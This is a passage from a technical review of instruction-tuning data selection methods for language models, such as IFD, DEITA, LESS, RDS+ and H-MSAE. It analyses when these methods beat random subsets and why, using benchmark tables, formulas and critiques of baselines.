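GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses of each model trained on selected data with those of the models trained on random data, using 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. DEITA was the only method that consistently beat random selection, and its advantage shrank by nearly 15% from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Cherry was the best method on Dolly at 5,000 examples and the worst at 10,000.

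The size of the pool helps explain how a ranking can reverse like this. Choosing 5,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples means finding the best third, while choosing 10,000 means finding the worst third to leave out. A score can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. The competing subsets also become more alike, since any two sets of 10,000 from a pool of 15,000 share at least 5,000 examples, so small differences decide the order. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so chance may have contributed too.

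A developer cannot rely on a small trial to pick a method for a larger budget. Diddee and Ippolito also tried to reduce the compute for a trial at the same budget by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, but the LoRA models' IFEval scores did not predict those of the fully trained models.

IFD is the only method that both replication studies tested. They used different pools and base models, so their agreement is stronger evidence than two runs of the same experiment would be. But neither study tested quality ratings by stronger models on a very large pool, the setting of one of the strongest recent claims. Xia and colleagues left out such ratings, and Diddee and Ippolito tried them only on pools of up to 196,000 examples.

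### Quality ratings and coverage on Tülu 3

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in the Tülu 3 instruction mixture. The method turns each conversation into a vector with Qwen3-8B. A sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector using a few active features out of many, then breaks the vector into broad and narrow concepts. The method builds the subset by repeatedly adding the example that most improves coverage of these concepts, giving more weight to examples that DEITA's scoring model rates highly.

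Repeated coverage of the same concept brings diminishing returns. Leaving out a small constant, the value of covering concept f is

value(f) = (Σ quality weight × strength of f in the example)^0.85

where the sum runs over the chosen examples. Doubling the sum multiplies the value by 1.8 instead of 2, so an example that adds a neglected concept is worth slightly more than another example of a common one. Finally, the method sorts the pool into 40 groups by length and gives each a quota proportional to its average length. This favours long conversations and offsets the scoring model's preference for short ones.

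Cui and colleagues separately averaged the scores from six automatically scored tests and three tests marked by a judge model, then weighted the two averages equally. The first two columns show the combined scores, and the last two show where the lead over random selection came from.

| Base model | Random | H-MSAE | Lead on scored tests | Lead on judged tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.3 | 46.3 | +1.7 | +4.3 |
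| Qwen3-4B | 55.5 | 58.2 | +1.0 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 | 61.6 | +4.5 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 58.6 | 61.9 | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 51.8 | −1.5 | +4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1 | 51.3 | −0.5 | +4.8 |

H-MSAE won on all six models, but mostly on the judged tests. Only Qwen3-8B shows a large lead on the scored tests, and its random baseline looks like an unlucky run. That baseline scored 70.4 on GSM8K and 66.7 on MMLU, while the random baseline for the model half its size scored 83.5 and 71.7. These two tests account for 4.2 points of Qwen3-8B's 4.5-point lead. The table has only one random run per model, so we can't check whether the low baseline was a fluke.

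The stronger evidence is a control that Cui and colleagues ran on Qwen3-4B with three seeds, drawing examples at random but with the same length quotas as their method, H-MSAE. The control averaged 56.6 and H-MSAE 58.9, a lead of 2.2 points that is well outside the variation between seeds. H-MSAE led by 2.6 points on the scored tests and 1.9 on the judged tests. A third subset, chosen by quality rating alone under the same quotas, averaged 58.1.

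Plain random selection scored 55.5 in its single run. Of the advantage over it, the length quotas account for roughly 1.1 points, the quality ratings for another 1.5, and concept coverage for the last 0.7. The quotas raised the random baseline's results by 3.5 points on judged tests and lowered them by 1.3 on scored tests, so much of the advantage on judged tests comes from choosing longer conversations. Matching the quotas does not exactly match the number of supervised tokens. Cui and colleagues ran a comparison with equal supervised tokens, but against another selection method, MIG, not random selection.

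MIG, which combines quality ratings with topic tags written by a language model, also beat the random baseline on all six models. Some older methods did not. ZIP, which had done well on WildChat, scored below random on all six, by 0.3 to 6.0 points. DEITA scored below random on three models and less than a point above it on the other three. Even on AlpacaEval, where Diddee and Ippolito had found that DEITA consistently beat random selection, it scored below random on two of the six.

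A second study from November 2026 also found an advantage on Tülu 3. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) divided the pool into as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example from each cluster. At small subset sizes, this method beat random selection and every other method they tried. The method uses no quality ratings, so the result separately supports the coverage part of H-MSAE.

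The same procedure roughly matched random selection on three multiple-choice question-answering datasets. Pandia and colleagues had first used these datasets to test five measures of difficulty, including perplexity and how much the model's confidence varies during training. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of each dataset. Random selection was always competitive and often best. The best difficulty measure differed between datasets but was the same for both models. These are narrow tasks, but the results show that random selection can be as hard to beat on a small pool as on a large one.

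### Larger wins on smaller pools

The biggest reported lead over random selection comes from a pool of 52,000 examples. Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, refined IFD to count only the response tokens whose probability changes most when the model reads the instruction, and to favour examples whose score stays high and steady after small random changes to the input. They selected 5% of Alpaca-GPT-4, about 2,600 examples. Across eight benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 57.6 with their method and 49.7 with random selection. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.7 with the better of their two versions and 43.0 with random selection.

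Most of the Qwen lead comes from GSM8K, where the random baseline scored 33.1, compared with 86.8 for T-SHIRT and 77.1 for the full dataset. Without GSM8K, the lead falls from 7.9 points to 1.4 with Qwen and from 4.7 to 2.1 with Llama. Training on a 2,600-example subset is unlikely to have destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. The model may instead have written its answers in a form that the marking program did not recognize. A second random draw would have shown whether the low score was typical, but Fu and colleagues report only one score for random selection.

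They also report a control that selects the longest responses, which came within a point of T-SHIRT on both models. On a larger pool of 300,000 examples from the Magpie dataset, they compared their method with IFD and the longest responses but not with random selection, so the results do not show whether the lead over random selection would hold with more data.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, also worked with Alpaca. For each example, they put the most similar other example in the prompt as a demonstration. They kept the examples where the demonstration helped least or did most harm, which they took as a sign that the model had something to learn. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained on 1%, 5%, 10% and 15% of the data chosen this way beat the model trained on all of it. Models trained on random subsets of the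 same sizes always lost to the full-data model.

That second result differs from what Diddee and Ippolito found with the same base model, LLaMA-7B. Random subsets of their data pools, which included Alpaca, often beat the full pools. The judging method may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 score each pair of responses in both orders, which corrects for position, but they describe no correction for length. Their low-ranked examples were mostly simple editing tasks, while the high-ranked ones included storytelling and explanations, which usually need longer answers. A control trained on the examples with the longest responses would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of their criterion. They did repeat every experiment three times.

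*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports gains from using 10% of Alpaca-GPT-4 and of WizardLM, but it mainly compares these results with the full data and other methods. It includes random selection only in an extra test on medical questions, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3 on the medical part of MMLU with the selected 30% of the data, 45.7 with a random 30%, and 71.3 with all of it. The gap between selected and random data is large, but again the random baseline has only one reported score, and it is surprisingly low.

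Two other papers from 2026 included random controls. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected up to 8,000 examples from separate pools of 80,000 in mathematics, programming and science. Their method compares the model's internal states when it processes the reference answer and when it processes its own answer. It keeps examples where the later layers differ more than the early layers would predict. Wang and colleagues report nearly 1.9 times the improvement from random selection.

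That ratio depends on a noisy baseline. With 8,000 random examples, the model improved by 8.3 points in mathematics and 5.6 in science, but not at all in programming. The programming test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, and the random baseline's score ranged from 28.0 to 32.9 across the four budgets without a clear trend. All methods shared one seed, which keeps the comparison even but leaves the variation between seeds unmeasured.

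*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)* started from the problem Diddee and Ippolito identified. On models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the best single criterion changed with the task and the model size, so the new method searches for a combination of selection steps instead. The method had the highest average on reasoning tests for all three base models. Random subsets were within 1.2 points of the full data on the same average, so a selection method had little lost performance to recover on that pool.

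### How far the findings conflict

Several of these studies tested IFD, which makes it a useful common measure. The table gives its lead over random selection in each.

| Study | Pool and subset | Random runs | Judged share of score | IFD lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | OpenHermes, 10,000 of 1 million | 5 | None | −4.3 and −3.0 |
| Xia and colleagues | WildChat, 10,000 of 440,000 | 5 | None | −1.7 and −0.3 |
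| Cui and colleagues | Tülu 3, 50,000 of 939,000 | 1 | Half | −0.7 to +2.9 |
| Fu and colleagues | Alpaca-GPT-4, 2,600 of 52,000 | 1 | A quarter | +4.0 and +7.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three pools, 8,000 of 80,000 each | 1 | None | −1.6 |

The same criterion, IFD, is four points worse than random selection in one study and seven points better in another. Part of the disagreement comes from the evaluation. Cui and colleagues found IFD ahead on the judged tests for every model, by between 1.6 and 3.9 points. On the scored tests, it led by more than half a point only on Qwen3-8B, whose random baseline did very badly, and it trailed by 4.3 points on Mistral-7B. Xia and colleagues used no judged tests, so they could not have found this kind of advantage.

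A single random draw is a weak basis for a claim that depends on one benchmark, so the number of draws matters most for the largest lead, which is IFD's in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. Removing GSM8K cuts that lead from 7.1 points to 0.5 with Qwen and from 4.0 to 1.5 with Llama. In the study by Xia and colleagues, the average scores of the five random draws never differed by more than 2.4 points, but scores on single benchmarks varied more. Llama3-8B's GSM8K score ranged from 52.6 to 60.3 across five random subsets of WildChat.

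Pool size explains less than it first seemed to about when selection methods beat random selection. Xia and colleagues plotted BBH scores for Llama3-8B and found that the methods beat random selection on the pools from their original papers, which had 10,000 to 300,000 examples, but did worse on a million. However, those pools also differed in source and quality. IFD did worse than random selection on pools of 80,000, while H-MSAE and MIG beat random selection on 939,000. A larger pool does make some faults worse, because a fixed budget then selects a smaller top fraction of the ranking. Ten thousand examples are the top 19% of Alpaca but the top 1% of OpenHermes, where IFD chose the very short instructions described earlier.

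Some of the differences in the table may also come from the scoring model. Fu and colleagues computed IFD with GPT-2, while Xia and colleagues used the model they were training.

The newer results leave the 2024 findings about the older methods mostly intact. On Tülu 3, ZIP and DEITA did no better against random selection than the replications suggested they would, and IFD's clearest gains depend on judged tests or a single weak baseline. H-MSAE is a better candidate for a real improvement because it beat a length-matched random baseline over three seeds, though only on one model and one pool. Cui and colleagues also ran their method on OpenHermes, where most of the older methods had failed, and beat MIG by 3.2 points, but they did not include a random baseline there.

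## Selecting data for a known target task

Target-free methods are meant to find data that will improve a model in general. A developer who knows the target task can instead use a query set of sample questions to find training examples that resemble it. This targeted selection has a better record against random baselines than target-free selection, although its advantage depends on the budget, the pool and how much the model still has to learn.

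### From sample questions to a training set

Most targeted methods turn every pool example and every query question into a vector, then compute the cosine similarity between each question and each example, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This gives a table with one row per query question and one column per pool example. A selection algorithm then uses the table to choose which examples fill the budget.

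RDS+, the method that Ivison and colleagues developed, builds its vectors from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as it reads. RDS+ averages the states from the last layer, giving the token at position i in a text of L tokens the weight

w_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

In a four-token text, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so only the later states reflect most of the text. The weighting makes a small difference. Across seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 46.4 with these weights, 45.8 with equal weights and 45.4 with the last token alone.

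LESS, the gradient influence method, can be written as a formula. After one training step on pool example p with learning rate η, the loss on query question q changes by approximately

ΔL_q ≈ −η (g_q · g_p)

where g_q · g_p is the dot product of the gradients for the two examples. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise a loss fastest.

To apply this idea to a large model, LESS first trains a small set of added parameters on a random part of the pool and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient for every query question and the update the optimizer would make for every pool example. A random projection compresses each of these vectors to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving the angles between them. For each pair of query question and pool example, LESS then averages the cosine similarity of their vectors over the checkpoints,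 weighted by the learning rate. It uses cosine similarity because the size of a gradient varies with the length of the text.

The original LESS paper scored each pool example by its highest similarity to any query question and selected the highest-scoring examples. Nayak and colleagues call this rule doubly greedy. Under it, a single query question with many close matches can use up most of the budget. Greedy round-robin avoids this by going through the query questions in turn and adding the most similar remaining example for each. GSM8K has eight query questions, so with a budget of 10,000 examples, each question adds 1,250.

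Optimal transport distributes a fixed amount of mass from each query question across the pool, with a penalty that grows with the distance to each example. The algorithm finds a distribution with a low total penalty and keeps the examples that receive the most mass. In Nayak and colleagues' version, the mass need not spread evenly over the pool, so irrelevant examples can receive almost none. A related method, KNN-KDE, divides each question's mass among its nearest neighbours and gives less to examples with many near-duplicates.

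### Results on pools of up to 5.8 million examples

Ivison and colleagues first selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and trained a separate Llama-2-7B model for each. They then selected a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
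| Embeddings (GTR encoder) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Embeddings (NV encoder) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run | Not run |
| Source-balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Uniform random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

With a budget of 10,000 examples, moving to the larger pool raised the average by about four points for RDS+ and for the GTR embeddings. IFD, the NV embeddings and both perplexity methods got worse, and the random baselines fell slightly. LESS would have required gradients for all 5.8 million examples at three checkpoints, which was more compute than the team had.

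Nearly all of RDS+'s improvement came from two tasks. Its GSM8K score rose from 20.9 to 33.9 and its AlpacaEval score from 42.3 to 53.5, while its scores on the other five tasks rose by less than a point on average. On MMLU and BBH, RDS+ beat the better of the two random baselines by less than a point even with the larger pool. Both benchmarks cover many subjects and kinds of problem, so a random sample from a broad pool may already suit them fairly well.

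The columns for 10,000 examples are relevant to a developer who needs a model for one task. In these columns, targeted methods choose a new subset for each task, whereas a random subset is the same whatever the task. The last column is more relevant to a developer who wants one model for everything. Only RDS+ and the GTR embeddings beat source-balanced random selection in that column, and the GTR embeddings do so by half a point.

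To choose one dataset for seven tasks, Ivison and colleagues scored each pool example on each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's query questions. They then cycled through the tasks, adding the highest-scoring example for each. When they averaged the seven scores instead, RDS+ fell from 50.9 to 47.9 and the GTR embeddings from 48.0 to 44.9. Similarities tend to be higher for GSM8K questions than for AlpacaEval instructions, so averaging probably filled the dataset with examples that suit GSM8K. With averaging, RDS+ would have beaten source-balanced random by only 0.4 points, and the GTR embeddings would have lost to it. Much of the benefit of targeting therefore came from giving every task an equal share of the budget.

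RDS+ also beat the Tülu 2 mixture, a hand-assembled dataset of the same size that scored 49.5. With 326,000 examples, about 6% of the pool, RDS+ came within 0.1 points of training on everything, and with more than a million it scored higher than the full pool.

The second pool, built from the sources of Tülu 3, was a harder test for selection. Ivison and colleagues chose 939,000 of its 4.8 million examples to train Llama-3.1-8B. RDS+ averaged 76.1, source-balanced random selection 74.7, and the official human-curated Tülu 3 mixture 73.3, so each beat the next by 1.4 points.

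The official mixture was also meant to improve safety, which none of the seven tests measures. About 12% of it comes from datasets on refusals, jailbreaks and other safety matters, roughly twice their share of the pool. RDS+ also beats random selection only narrowly. AlpacaEval accounts for most of the lead (80.2 against 72.4), and without that benchmark the lead shrinks to about half a point. The RDS+ score comes from a single run, while each random score is a mean of three.

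### Separating the vectors from the algorithm

Earlier papers changed the representation, the selection algorithm, the pool and the budget at once, so it was hard to tell which choice mattered. Nayak and colleagues varied the representation and the algorithm separately. They used a pool of about 198,000 Tülu 2 examples, five target tasks and budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, and trained three Llama-2-7B models for each condition. For the random baseline, they drew a new subset each time.

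They first tested whether similarity to the query set predicts loss. They ordered the pool by similarity, cut it into ten bands, trained a model on the top 500 examples from each band and measured its loss on the query questions. With LESS, the loss rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest on all five tasks. With RDS+ and the GTR embeddings, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. On BBH, the RDS+ band farthest from the query set gave the lowest loss.

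A lower loss on the query questions did not always mean better test scores. In the nearest band, the GTR embeddings gave a much higher query loss than LESS but better test scores on four of the five tasks. The loss measures how well the model predicts a reference answer word for word, while a benchmark usually checks only the final answer. A method can therefore lower the query loss, as LESS does, without choosing the most useful data.

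In the comparison of algorithms that all used LESS vectors, the doubly greedy rule from the original LESS paper did worst on three of the five tasks, probably because it favoured examples close to only some of the query questions. Round-robin worked best at small budgets, and the optimal transport methods did better at larger ones. Weak results for LESS in earlier papers may therefore be due to the algorithm rather than the gradients.

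In *LESSER*, Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026) reprinted that study's scores for four of the tasks and repeated the experiment for the fifth, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows how far LESS and RDS+, both with round-robin, were ahead of random selection for Llama-2-7B.

| Task | LESS, 1,000 examples | LESS, 10,000 | RDS+, 1,000 | RDS+, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | +5.2 | +1.5 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
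| MMLU-Pro | +2.9 | +0.3 | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K | +4.2 | +5.3 | +7.2 | +6.9 |
| HumanEval | −1.4 | −4.0 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| BBH | +1.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Average | +2.5 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +1.2 |

The average leads shrank as the budget grew, but on GSM8K both methods kept a large lead at 10,000 examples. The HumanEval results are the least reliable because the test set has only 148 problems. RDS+ had more text to train on than LESS, because it chose longer examples and the budgets limited only the number of examples. Nayak and colleagues suspect that this helped RDS+ at larger budgets.

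### Why the lead shrinks

Nayak and colleagues prove a limit on how much targeting can gain. Let B be the budget and d the number of dimensions in the vectors. Under simplifying assumptions, training on a random subset gives a test loss that exceeds the loss from the subset closest to the query set by at most

C × (a·B^(−1/d) + b·B^(−1/2) + W(pool, queries) + W(subset, queries))

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. The factors C, a and b do not depend on the budget. The terms with a and b shrink as B grows because a larger random sample represents the pool more closely. The distance between the pool and the query set doesn't shrink, so a random sample from an unsuitable pool remains unsuitable however large it is.

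The formula predicts the direction of the trend but not its size. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so increasing B from 500 to 10,000 reduces B^(−1/d) by less than 0.04%. Nayak and colleagues note that the data may occupy far fewer dimensions, in which case the term would fall faster. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which language models do not have.

A simpler reason to expect the lead to shrink is that a larger budget forces the method to accept weaker matches. Another possible reason is that targeting works partly by speeding up early learning, which matters less in a longer run. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this in training runs of 80 updates. Models trained on LESS subsets typically achieved 82% of their total reduction in query loss within the first ten updates, compared with 35% for models trained on random subsets.

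Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of LESS that needs less compute because it uses gradients from only the model's output layer. With a budget of 5,000 examples, the two versions shared only about 360, yet their test scores differed by 1.3 points on average across all models, tasks and budgets. Many quite different subsets can apparently have similar effects on a model, so a good method doesn't need to find one particular set of best examples.

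### Newer models and a newer pool

Nayak and colleagues repeated their experiments with four newer models. LESS distances still predicted the query loss for all of them, but predicted test scores less reliably for models already trained on very large amounts of text. In Zhang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, LESS averaged about one point higher than random selection with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples. RDS+ was 0.3 points behind random selection with 1,000 examples and 0.1 points ahead with 10,000.

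Sometimes training on any of the subsets failed to improve the model. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored higher on MMLU-Pro before fine-tuning than after. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the pool lacked useful examples or that test questions had leaked into the model's pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues examined the same test and found a third possible explanation: many fine-tuned models did not write their answers in the expected form, so the scores depended mainly on format. When they repeated the test with five worked examples in the prompt, all four methods they compared, including random selection, scored within 1.3 points of each other for every model at budgets of 5,000 and 10,000.

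Format may also explain the most extreme result in their tables, as it may for the weak GSM8K baseline in the T-SHIRT experiments. OLMo3-7B averaged 61.5 on GSM8K with 1,000 random examples, 28.7 with 5,000, and 70.0 with 10,000. LESS scored 73.0 with 5,000 examples, an apparent lead of 44 points over random selection. The random scores at 5,000 also varied widely between runs.

Nayak and colleagues then replaced the pool with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the instruction data for Olmo 3. With this pool, RDS+ and the GTR embeddings often matched or beat LESS on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K, while LESS remained best on TyDiQA. No selection algorithm was consistently best, and random selection was competitive at the larger budgets. The ranking of methods on one pool is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, even with the same tasks and models.

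There may be better ways to use the query set. *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026) trains a network to score examples, using 50,000 examples from the Tülu 2 pool and a validation set from the target task. Over two tasks and six settings, the network's selections beat random selection by 4.9 points on average, RDS+ by about 2 and LESS by about 2.6.

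### Reversing training and validation

Computing a gradient for every pool example takes a lot of compute. *Train on Validation (ToV)* avoids this by using a symmetry in the approximation behind LESS. The dot product of two gradients is the same in either order, so if a small training step on one example lowers the loss on another, a small step on the second should lower the loss on the first by about the same amount. ToV therefore trains briefly on the target examples, measures how much the loss on each pool example changes, and favours the examples with the largest changes.

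The experiments used Llama-3-8B and three instruction datasets. One dataset served as the target, and the pool of 36,864 examples came from one or more of the three. ToV selected between 1,024 and 8,192 examples. In the main results, half of each subset was top-scoring examples and half was chosen at random, which kept the data varied. Every model trained for the same number of updates, so smaller subsets went through more epochs. Each result is an average over ten runs.

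In most set-ups, ToV gave a lower test loss than both random selection and LESS. In some cases, it improved on random selection by at least as much as doubling the number of random examples did. This reduces the data needed but not the training compute, since the number of updates stayed constant. ToV did slightly better than random selection even when the whole pool came from the target dataset, so that every random example was already relevant.

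These results are hard to compare with the benchmark studies. The ToV paper measured the loss on reference answers, which can fall without test scores improving, as the experiments with LESS showed. It also used 1,024 target examples, while the other methods had eight for GSM8K and nine for TyDiQA. With 1,024 examples, a developer could fine-tune on them directly. The paper compares ToV with random selection, an uncertainty score and LESS, but not with this option.

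### What the sample questions contribute

A targeted method has information that a random baseline lacks, so its lead could come from that information or from how the method uses it. Selection with NV embeddings used the same query questions as RDS+ but scored lower than source-balanced random selection on the seven-task test. Query questions are therefore not enough to beat random selection without a good way to match them to the pool.

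Ivison and colleagues also kept RDS+ fixed and changed the questions. On the Tülu 2 pool, RDS+ averaged 50.9 with questions from the seven target tasks, 50.4 with questions from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests to chatbots, and 47.8 with ordinary conversations from WildChat. Source-balanced random selection scored 47.5. The choice of questions therefore seems to matter, even though questions from the target tasks scored only half a point higher than Arena Hard, because WildChat conversations scored only 0.3 points above random.

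The result was very different on the Tülu 3 pool, where RDS+ scored 76.1 when it selected data using questions from the target tasks but only 67.3 when it used Arena Hard, more than seven points below random selection. Three quarters of the drop came from SQuAD and TyDiQA, which compare the model's words with a short reference answer, while the AlpacaEval score rose. Arena Hard questions need much longer answers, so the selected data may have taught the model to write too much for these tests.

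Sample questions may therefore help partly by showing what an answer should look like. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ averaged 45.1 when it compared only the responses and 43.2 when it compared only the prompts, even though some responses were little more than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Learning the right format is useful if the model will be used with the same format in practice, but it is a smaller achievement than learning mathematics or a language.

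Selecting data for one task can also reduce performance on others. In *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026), LESS scored 48.1 on MMLU against 47.8 for the paper's own method, but averaged 39.9 across all tasks against 41.3. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the query set.

Targeted selection has the clearest advantage over random selection when the task is narrow, relevant examples are rare in the pool, the budget is small and the model still has much to learn. GSM8K with Llama-2-7B is one such case, and targeting kept its lead there even at larger budgets. With a strong recent model, a carefully curated pool or a test covering many subjects, random selection is often within a point or two of targeted selection. Random selection can be the safer choice if the sample questions do not represent the intended use.

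## Why a random subset is hard to beat

When there is no target task, random subsets often match or beat scored ones. This is surprising because even a crude score uses some information about the examples, and a random draw uses none. One explanation for why scored subsets lose is that high-scoring examples come from too narrow a part of the pool, often because the score tracks something superficial such as length. Another explanation, which mainly accounts for ties, is that the choice of examples matters little because they repeat one another and the model has already learned most of what they contain.

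### A random draw keeps the pool's proportions

Suppose a pool contains 100,000 examples, half of them mathematics problems and half writing tasks, and a developer scores each one for difficulty. Within each kind of task, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the mathematics problems score one point higher on average. A random 1,000 examples would contain about 500 of each kind, give or take 16. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples would contain about 950 mathematics problems and 50 writing tasks. The top 10,000 would contain about 8,700 mathematics problems and 1,300 writing tasks, so the imbalance grows as selection becomes stricter.

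This happens even if the score ranks the examples perfectly within each kind of task. If the error on each kind is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples of that kind, and the developer cares equally about both kinds, each selected example would have to be worth more than three and a half random ones to match random selection at a budget of 1,000. At a budget of 10,000, it would need to be worth only about 1.8.

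If poor coverage is the problem, selecting high-scoring examples within each cluster should reduce it. Xia and colleagues tried this with four criteria on OpenHermes, selecting 10,000 examples each time. The table gives the average scores.

| Criterion | Qwen2-7B, whole pool | Qwen2-7B, within clusters | Llama3-8B, whole pool | Llama3-8B, within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 54.0 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 52.5 |
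| IFD | 55.1 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Random, mean of five | 58.1 | – | 53.0 | – |

Clustering improved the highest-loss rule by 3.2 and 4.9 points. It helped IFD on one model, slightly hurt it on the other, and hardly changed SelectIT. None of the eight clustered subsets beat the random mean.

The individual benchmark scores may explain why the averages moved so unevenly. With Qwen2-7B, the highest-loss rule lowered the GSM8K score to 55.0, from 72.4 before any training. Adding clustering raised it to 81.1, while the other five scores fell by 1.3 points on average. With IFD on the same model, clustering raised MMLU from 56.7 to 66.8 but lowered HumanEval from 68.5 to 59.7. The unclustered subsets may have contained too many examples of some kinds and too few of others. Spreading the budget more evenly would then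 improve the skills that had too few examples and weaken those that had too many. However, each score comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes may be noise.

The same problem appears outside language models. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) compared ten scores for pruning ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Pruning with any of these scores made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy, so the researchers partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments.

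### Scores that track length

Xia and colleagues attribute IFD's preference for short instructions to perplexity, which tends to be very high for short texts. The ratio in IFD's definition probably adds to the effect. An instruction of a few words can give the model little information about a long answer, so it barely lowers the loss on that answer. The score then stays close to 1, which the method treats as a sign of a valuable example.

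The highest-loss rule favours long responses for a more mechanical reason. In Xia and colleagues' formula, the score is the sum of the loss over all tokens, not the average. A 500-token response with a loss of 0.5 bits per token scores 250, while a much less predictable 100-token response, at 2 bits per token, scores only 200. The rule doesn't select for any particular kind of instruction, so it picks many simple instructions with long answers.

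Length bias isn't always harmful. With Llama3-8B, choosing the longest examples within clusters scored 56.2, above the random mean of 53.0. The highest-loss rule scored only 52.5 within clusters, although it also favours length. High loss may therefore also pick out less useful examples, such as odd or faulty ones. Similarly, Sorscher and colleagues found that the hardest photographs under two of their scores looked like idiosyncratic outliers, while the easiest were nearly identical to one another.

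### Measuring coverage against difficulty

Pandia and colleagues measured how well coverage predicts accuracy, using the three multiple-choice datasets on which random selection had kept up with their difficulty scores. The datasets cover social situations, common sense and short narratives (Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA). Pandia and colleagues picked them because training on all the data raised accuracy by at least ten points, which left room for selection to matter. The five difficulty scores were:

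- Perplexity, with high values counting as hard.
- Confidence, the average probability the model gives to the correct answer over the course of training, with low values counting as hard.
- Variability, the standard deviation of that probability.
- Variance of gradients (VoG), which is high when an example's gradients keep changing during training.
- Pointwise V-usable information (PVI), which compares a model trained on questions and answers with one trained on the answers alone. It is low when reading the question does little to make the answer more likely.

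VoG had the highest average accuracy of the five.

To measure coverage, Pandia and colleagues represented every example by the model's last hidden state and grouped the examples by k-means. They then compared the share of the pool in each cluster, P, with the share of the subset, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over clusters of P log(P / M). The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the pool. In the example with mathematics and writing, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples would have a divergence of about 0.2 bits, and a typical random draw would have less than 0.001.

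Random subsets had the lowest average divergence for every dataset, model and subset size. This is almost true by definition, because a random draw differs from its pool only by sampling noise. The rank correlation between divergence and accuracy, which ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, is more informative, but it combines subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets usually resemble the pool more closely and also give higher accuracy, so size alone could produce much of the correlation. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that coverage causes the higher accuracy.

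Another of their experiments better separates difficulty from diversity. It compared taking one random example from each cluster with taking the one with the highest perplexity. Both versions draw on every cluster, so they differ mainly in difficulty. Choosing the harder examples brought no noticeable gain, and at small subset sizes it sometimes lowered accuracy. D² Pruning, a published method that balances difficulty and diversity, did worse than VoG in most cases.

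Coverage would also explain why taking one example per cluster only matched random selection on these datasets, since a random draw from a fairly uniform dataset already covers it well. Tülu 3 contains many more kinds of task. Pandia and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B on parts of a 50,000-example sample of it and tested MMLU, BBH and HumanEval. These are the averages of the three scores:

| Method | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
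|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per cluster | 46.9 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| VoG | 45.7 | 46.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Variability | 28.0 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| Perplexity | 26.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 47.1 |
| Confidence | 40.9 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 46.5 |

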